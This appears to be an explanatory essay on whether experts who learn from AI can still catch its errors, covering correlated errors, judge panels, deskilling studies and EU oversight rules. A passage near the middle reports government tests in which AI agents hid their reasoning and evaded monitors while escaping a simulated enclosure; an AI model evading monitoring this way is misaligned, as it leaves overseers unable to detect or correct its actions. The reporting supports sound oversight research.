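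For yes-or-no votes, the formula is only a rough guide. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Kaniovski showing that groups with identical correlations between pairs can have very different majority accuracy. Suppose three judges are each wrong in 20% of cases and each pair is wrong together in 4%, so that r is zero. If all three are never wrong at once, the majority is wrong in 12% of cases, but someone is always right. If the third judge is always wrong when the other two are, the majority is wrong in only 4% of cases, but in those cases nobody is there to object. Finding out how often a whole panel will miss an error therefore requires measuring it directly.

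### When firms share an algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that an unforeseen flaw affects them all at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

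In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a shared algorithm, which gives both firms the same list. The second firm to hire takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

Suppose one candidate is outstanding. A recruiter puts her first 60% of the time and the algorithm does so 65% of the time. When the algorithm fails to put her first, it puts her second half the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a firm using a separate ranking is just as likely to spot her after the other firm has hired someone else. Each firm's chance of hiring her is then:

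| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | 41.25% | 45.5% |
| This firm uses its recruiter | 40.5% | 42% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. But each then has a 41.25% chance of hiring her, compared with 42% if both had used their recruiters. If the algorithm overlooks her, the second firm is still working from the same list, whereas a second recruiter would have judged the candidates independently.

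Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two conditions, which many standard models of ranking satisfy. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either must on average be better than its second choice. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it uses a less accurate ranking. In one standard model, the first condition fails and sharing an algorithm has no effect. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from it regardless. The losses can also be small. In one of their examples, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a limit to the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

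Experts who learn from an engine differ from these firms in several ways. Two firms can't hire the same person, but two doctors can give the same correct diagnosis without any loss. Experts also copy only part of what they do from the engine, so their judgements are less alike than two copies of one list. On the other hand, a firm in the model can go back to its recruiter at any time, and the recruiter's judgement will be as independent as before. If a whole profession has trained with the same engine, there may be no one left whose judgement is that independent.

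### Does agreement with the AI just mean being right?

For yes-or-no verdicts, a checker who shares the AI's errors will necessarily catch few of them, unless she has some way of checking other than forming her own opinion. Whether experts' errors come to match the AI's is an empirical question about what people learn.

As with match rates in Go, one objection is that experts may agree with an AI more because they have become better. The independent doctor agrees with the AI in 77% of cases. Agreement rises to 88% if she reduces her error rate to 8% by learning, without picking up the AI's errors, and to 95% if she reaches 8% by copying.

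We can separate the two with a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its largest possible value. The doctor who learned scores 0, and the doctor who copied scores (0.954 − 0.878)/(1 − 0.878), or 0.62. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take account of how confident each judge is.

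This measure requires knowing which answers are right, and Go researchers usually have only another engine's evaluations to go by. There seems to be no study of whether professionals have become more likely to make an engine's mistakes in positions where it is known to be wrong. Engines' known flaws don't settle the question, because they rarely come up in normal games. The objection therefore holds against inferring shared errors from similar openings or rising match rates. Experts could plausibly absorb an AI's errors where they accept its answers without checking, but for Go this is still a conjecture.

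Two judges can make the same error without copying each other, because some questions mislead both. This happens even with AI systems trained by different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how 71 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Whether a shared error comes from copying or from a misleading question, neither judge will catch it in the other's work.

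### Checks that do not depend on expert judgement

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. A person who checks this way doesn't need to be as good as the AI, and it doesn't matter how much she has copied from it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems have shown promise in checking work of this kind, although they suspect a shared preference for a certain style could still influence a judge's score.

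How much a human check helps depends on whether the checker has a procedure other than repeating the original task. An amateur Go player has one for the ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo misjudges, but a professional comparing two quiet positions has to do roughly what the engine did, and any bias she learned from it will affect her answer. The checker also has to carry out the procedure, and may not do so if the engine is nearly always right.

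Computers can do some checks without human judgement. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and a software test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. If such checks were available for everything, independent experts would matter much less.

However, someone still has to decide what to prove or test. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders over £100. The AI writes a program that gives it on orders of £100 or more, then writes a test that checks for the discount at exactly £100. The program passes because the test contains the same misunderstanding, and only someone with their own idea of what the shop wanted would notice. Similarly, a valid proof can prove the wrong theorem. Formal checks therefore reduce the amount of independent judgement needed, but people still have to judge what the work is supposed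 to do.

Contradictions can also reveal errors even when no one knows the right answer. If an AI accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, it must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs like this to find errors that two language models shared. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were wrong but consistent.

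A Go player can apply the same idea when KataGo loses from a position it rated as 99% won. But if an engine slightly overrates a kind of position every time it appears, that error won't produce a contradiction.

### Can other AI systems do the checking?

If human experts have become too similar to one AI to check it independently, another AI may not be a better check. Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, after allowing for those models' accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a rival as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions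 the smaller model scored 41% and the rival 51%.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later studies have found much the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for panels they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. But Kohli estimated the human figure from a large pool of individual answers, so it may not hold for experts who have all trained with the same machine.

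Adding more models to a panel doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. This was more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

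Choosing a checker from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read models' verdicts from their internal activity. With the first, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly. A less similar model can also be less accurate, and the share of false claims that both models accept depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors.

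A second AI can still be a useful check. When two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, each catches (1 − p)(1 − r) of the other's errors. If both are wrong 5% of the time and r is 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, the second AI catches 58% of the first one's errors. In 1,000 cases it raises 58 objections, half of them correct. Kohli measured the correlation on questions the models often got wrong, so it could be different here. On these figures, though, the second AI is a far better checker than the doctor who copies 80% of verdicts, and it raises many fewer false alarms than the doctor who copies nothing.

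The independent doctor can catch errors that the two systems share. In this example they share 21, and she would catch about 17 of them if her errors are independent of both systems'. A hospital could sensibly let AI systems do most of the checking and keep some doctors who form their opinions without them.

Checkers also depend on what they can see. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on leading AI systems before their release. The tests covered how easily a monitor can catch an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, doing something undesirable. The monitor is typically another AI, which reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening,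 some faster than they had expected.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent systems increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where researchers told them to escape from a weak simulated enclosure, they also evaded a monitor more often when it saw only their actions. If the written reasoning leaves out the important step, a human checker and an AI monitor that both rely on it will miss the same thing, even if they think differently.

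### When the work is beyond the checker

A more basic objection is that people may not be skilled enough to check superhuman work at all. If a Go professional's objections to KataGo's moves are no better than chance, her independence is of little use.

But a weaker judge can be right about things that a stronger one gets wrong. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained small language models on a set of tasks and compared them with larger models trained on the correct answers. The larger models were right about 86% of the time and the smaller ones about 79%. The published averages imply that the smaller models correctly answered roughly a fifth of the questions that the larger ones got wrong. That share would have been 79% if their errors had been independent, so the small models lost most of their potential as checkers by failing on the same questions. They still disagreed with the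 larger models slightly more often when the larger models were wrong than when they were right.

False alarms become a serious problem as the AI improves. If it is wrong in one of 1,000 cases and an independent expert is wrong in 200 of them, a hospital would have to examine about 250 of her objections to find each real error. That might be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses, but hardly for Go moves. Someone also has to be able to find out who is right. A doctor can order a biopsy, and a Go player can sometimes play out a fight until one side's stones are captured. If the only way to find out is to ask a stronger AI, the person's objection can at most help decide what that AI should examine.

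## Whether people who work with AI can still catch its errors

The right diagnosis is often known eventually, so researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong AI advice and count how often the doctors follow it. Nobody seems to have done this with Go professionals.

A doctor may miss the same tumour as an AI for different reasons. She may have lost the skill to find such tumours alone after years of working with the AI. She may still have the skill but rely too much on the AI, and stop looking when it flags nothing. Or she may have learned from the AI what tumours look like, so that she makes the same mistake even when she looks carefully.

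Testing doctors without the AI helps to distinguish over-reliance from lost skill and from having learned to think like the AI. Errors from over-reliance should largely disappear. A doctor who has lost skill will make more errors of every kind, while one who has learned to think like the AI will err mainly where the AI does. Hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has given her own prevents over-reliance, but it can't restore a lost skill or change how she thinks.

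### What advice does to one person and to ten

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* that people who received an AI's advice became more accurate, but their answers became more alike. They also lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI does not.

In the experiment, 458 Americans recruited online each classified 100 images. For each image, they chose among ten categories, such as breeds of dog, and were given 13 sample pictures of each category. One group worked alone, another saw an image-recognition network's recommendation, and a third saw both the recommendation and the network's confidence in it. The network classified 77 of the images correctly.

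In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) reused these data to compare single people with crowds of up to ten. One person with advice was about 12 percentage points more accurate than one without, and about 3 points more accurate than the network. The figures in the next table are approximate because they come from the paper's straight-line fits to the results.

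| Network's certainty | One person alone | One person with advice | Ten people alone | Ten people with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 54% | 81% | 53% |
| 75% | 67% | 80% | 86% | 82% |
| 95% | 73% | 94% | 89% | 99% |

When the network's confidence is low, ten people working alone do far better than one, because they make different mistakes. Ten people who see the network's advice do no better than one, as we would expect if they mostly accept the same recommendation. When the network's confidence is very high, the group with advice does better than the group without it.

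In the 2021 paper's simulations, groups with AI advice were also far less effective than groups without it. However, the participants were not experts, and the task took them about an hour, which is too short a time to lose a skill. The experiment therefore mostly shows over-reliance in the moment.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Trained professionals also follow wrong advice. The clearest estimate of this in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

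| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of AI errors that the radiologists caught, and even the most experienced caught fewer than half. But the right suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, so the table doesn't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without suggestions. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, did measure that baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

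People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss each reasoning question with a chatbot for up to five minutes. When participants learned the right answer after every conversation, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and one that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, so they did not learn which chatbot to trust.

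The researchers chose questions that people find hard. In a trial run, students answered only 47% correctly, though each question had two possible answers. Experts working in their own subject should have more knowledge to check advice against. Still, Jones and colleagues found little sign that true claims persuaded people more than false ones. Participants who received feedback learned how much to trust the adviser, but this doesn't show that they could tell which of its answers were wrong.

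AI advice may also suppress doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. This matters for catching errors because saying "I don't know" often leads people to look again.

In other experiments, people have instead tended to stick with their own judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, faked videos, hotel reviews and other subjects. People kept a correct first verdict 80% of the time when the AI disagreed, but switched from a wrong one only 34% of the time when the AI was right. People may hold a view more firmly if they formed it before seeing the advice.

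Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which people put in less effort as the AI gets better, because their own work is less likely to change the result. People can therefore do worse with a more accurate AI than with a less accurate one.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopies in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The clinics switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the clinics introduced the AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years'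 experience.

The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it appeared at all four clinics.

However, the study was observational, and the clinics' patient mix and workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see other patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as before. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, so they could not check whether busier doctors were hurrying.

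The examinations with AI are a further reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a smaller share than without AI a few months earlier. Yet in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. A loss of skill might explain the lower rate, but so might rushed examinations or patients with fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

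Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change of habit, which is probably easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that evidence is scarce on whether such systems train or deskill doctors. The Polish result is a good reason to run proper trials, but it doesn't establish that working with AI destroys skill.

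### Narrower topics and similar advertisements

If people come to think like an AI, their work should become more alike. In the largest study of this kind, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. They used a language model to map the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then sampled batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered.

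Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others, and the scientists who followed up on them engaged with each other 22% less. But scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Each scientist therefore had a good reason to use AI, even if it narrowed the range of science as a whole.

Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, and less than 1% of the papers used it. A tool that suits only some topics would produce the same gap even if no scientist had changed topic. They think the main reason for the concentration is that AI needs data and some topics have much more of it. Most of the tools were older methods for analysing data, which don't produce opinions that a scientist could absorb.

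Sinan Aral and his colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 teams to make advertisements for a real organisation, either with AI or with people only, so the comparison doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI. Fast Company Middle East reports that the teams with AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text, but that their advertisements looked strikingly similar.

The sameness may disappear once these teams stop using AI. To show that people have learned to think like an AI, researchers would have to take the AI away and see whether people still make its particular mistakes. None of these studies did that. There is good evidence that people follow wrong advice when an AI gives it to them, but much less that AI permanently reduces their skill or changes how they think.

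### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers have tested early verdicts and explanations more directly than the other safeguards. Support for the others comes from related experiments or from theory.

A person who records a verdict before seeing the AI's can't have copied it from the AI's answer. Reviewers can later use the record to check whether she changed a correct answer after seeing the AI's. This protects against over-reliance, but an expert who learned her judgements from the AI will make its mistakes in the verdict she records.

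Berger and colleagues tested a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated the procedure by combining verdicts that people had already given without advice.

In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice, and 17 points less accurate than people alone. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

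This happens because two people now have to be right before the procedure can correct the AI. If each person independently catches 80% of its errors, both will catch a given error only 64% of the time. In the experiments, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, because the cases it got wrong also tended to mislead people.

Whether a tie-breaker helps depends on how good the AI is. Suppose each of two independent doctors misreads 20% of 1,000 scans:

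| | AI misreads 200 scans | AI misreads 50 scans |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors the doctors correct | 128 | 32 |
| New errors the doctors introduce | 32 | 38 |
| Errors left | 104 | 56 |

The doctors halve the errors of an AI that is about as good as they are, but they slightly increase the errors of the better AI. With the better AI, the hospital needs a more reliable tie-breaker than a second doctor.

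Research on groups that combine people and AI has also had varied results. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people often knew the answer when the AI failed, and adding even one AI to a group of people, or one person to a group of AIs, substantially improved accuracy. But in a contest to predict the success of technology ventures, adding human judgement made the AI less accurate, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

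A simpler approach is to delay the AI's advice or show it only when it differs from the person's own answer. Kokje tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, with people deciding whether two photographs showed the same face. This reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people also ignored more of its correct advice.

Hospitals could also withhold the AI's advice only where it is least reliable. In the image experiment, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta looked for the best way to use 100 human judgements on 100 images. The best plan left the 64 easiest images to the network, gave the next 16 to one person each with advice, and gave the hardest 20 to panels of four or five people without advice. This plan was 19.5 points more accurate than assigning one unaided person to each image, while giving everyone advice added 11.7 points.

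The plan was tested in a simulation, and it relies on the network's certainty to identify the hard images. That would fail where an AI is confident but wrong, as the Go program KataGo is about rings of stones.

### Practice and hidden tests

Regular work without AI is the obvious way to preserve skill, but its benefit is mostly inferred. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, ordinary unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors learned afterwards what they had missed.

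Unaided practice on real patients can also leave more adenomas undetected. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, doctors will miss adenomas in about 81 more of every 1,000 people they examine without it. Practising on recorded examinations avoids this, but doctors can't choose where to point the camera in a recording.

Practice maintains people's ability to find errors, but a hospital also needs to know whether its doctors actually find them. It could add test cases to their normal work, in which it knows the correct answer and the AI's answer is wrong, and count how many the doctors catch. Airport security software does something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Without such cases, a hospital whose AI errs once in 1,000 scans would have to wait for about 20,000 scans to collect 20 errors.

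Even a test with 20 AI errors gives only a rough estimate of how well a doctor catches them. If she catches 16, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. The hospital also needs to include cases where the AI is right, so that it can count false alarms.

Which errors the hospital uses in the test matters more than how many. If it invents them by reversing clear verdicts, doctors will catch them easily and the result will overstate how well they catch errors. Real AI errors that were discovered later are a fairer test.

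Dratsch and colleagues' experiment shows that this kind of test can measure how often people catch an AI's errors. It is less certain that the test also helps them catch more. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback teaches people how far to trust an adviser in general, and a doctor who becomes more suspicious of every verdict will raise more false alarms. Hidden tests also take up working time, and the hospital has to withdraw each false verdict before it affects a patient.

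### Different advisers and separate training

Giving people different advice can make second opinions more useful. Fügener and colleagues proposed adapting the AI's recommendations to the person who receives them, and found that this worked well for individuals and for simulated crowds. Gupta, one of the researchers, describes systems that adapt to each worker's pattern of decisions in Purdue University's *Beware the Borgs* (2025). To build such a system, an employer would need detailed records of every worker's past judgements.

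Another way is to consult AI systems from different developers, although these share many mistakes. Showing a person several AI opinions at once can also create what *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls conformity pressure, where someone who would question one adviser may give in to three that agree. It is probably safer to compare the systems' answers first and tell the checker only which cases they disagree on.

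A profession could also train some of its members without AI, or with a different one, and let the groups compare results only occasionally. The support for this comes mainly from theoretical models of partly separated groups, and it seems nobody has tested it on professionals who learn from AI. The nearest evidence is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their estimates over five rounds. Even mild influence, such as seeing the average of the others' answers, undermined the crowd's accuracy.

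If the AI is a good teacher, a group trained without it would learn more slowly, and its patients would receive worse care. A profession might need only a small group like this, since a few independent people can check the cases on which everyone else agrees.

### Explanations

Giving checkers the AI's reasons has had disappointing results, even though a recommendation alone leaves them nothing to examine. Four of Berger and colleagues' datasets included AI explanations, in 16 experimental conditions. The procedure with separate verdicts and no explanations was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with advice alone.

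*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested increasingly detailed displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People followed 67.8% of the correct advice with the least detailed display and 77.4% with the most detailed one, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The added detail led people to follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they caught fewer of its errors, although their overall accuracy rose because most of the advice was right.

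In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased AI answers greatly reduced the benefit that doctors got from the AI's help, and having the AI analyse the case further did not restore that benefit.

An explanation is more useful if the person can check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. A Go player can test a line of play by laying it out on the board, as the chess grandmasters could when they studied AlphaZero's calculations. But a dermatologist who is told that a lesion "looks irregular" has nothing new to test.

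Showing people how certain the AI is takes little effort and may help groups, although Fügener, Walzner and Gupta saw no meaningful improvement from it. For an image on which the network was only 40% sure, their fitted lines put one person's accuracy at 55% with the certainty shown and 54% without it. For ten people, the figures are 62% and 53%, but even 62% is far below the 81% that ten people reached with no advice.

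### Chess that players can't prepare at home

Chess players have gone further and changed the game so that memorised engine lines no longer apply. In Chess960, which Magnus Carlsen promotes under the name Freestyle chess, a random draw picks one of 960 arrangements of the pieces behind the pawns. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks.

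Players learn the starting position only shortly before the game and can't prepare thoroughly for all 960, so they have to think for themselves from the first move. If preparing openings for one position takes 100 hours, preparing all 960 equally well would take 96,000 hours, or about 46 years of full-time work.

Abolishing castling is a milder change. Castling moves the king to safety behind its pawns and brings a rook into play. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik argued that the game would be livelier without it, and he worked with DeepMind on *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, which explored this and other rule changes. Existing opening lines that depend on castling become useless. But there is still only one starting position, and AlphaZero taught itself the new game as it had the old one. Players could study the openings it played most often and soon have new lines to memorise.

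Neither change makes players' judgement independent of engines. Someone who has learned from an engine to value a certain kind of pawn advance will still value it when the pieces start on different squares. The new positions prevent players from relying on remembered moves, but players keep the beliefs they learned from engines, including any mistaken ones. No study seems to have tested whether Chess960 players are better at spotting an engine's errors.

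Unfamiliar positions are a more promising test. A player like Mina, who memorised a move without learning the reason for it, will do badly in them, whereas a player like Jun, who knows the reason, can work out whether it still applies. A hospital can similarly test its doctors on kinds of cases they have never seen the AI judge.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

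These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

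People can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. Very experienced radiologists presumably know that software makes mistakes, yet they caught fewer than half of the errors in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require them to reach a verdict before they see the system's.

The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This prevents one person from just signing off another's decision. But they all start from the match that the system proposed, so it could mislead them in the same way.

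The doctor in the earlier example adopts 80% of an AI's verdicts and so misses most of its errors. She may be well trained, know about automation bias and have the authority to overrule the system, and she disagrees with it often enough to look conscientious. An inspector who checked that a qualified person had reviewed every scan would find nothing wrong.
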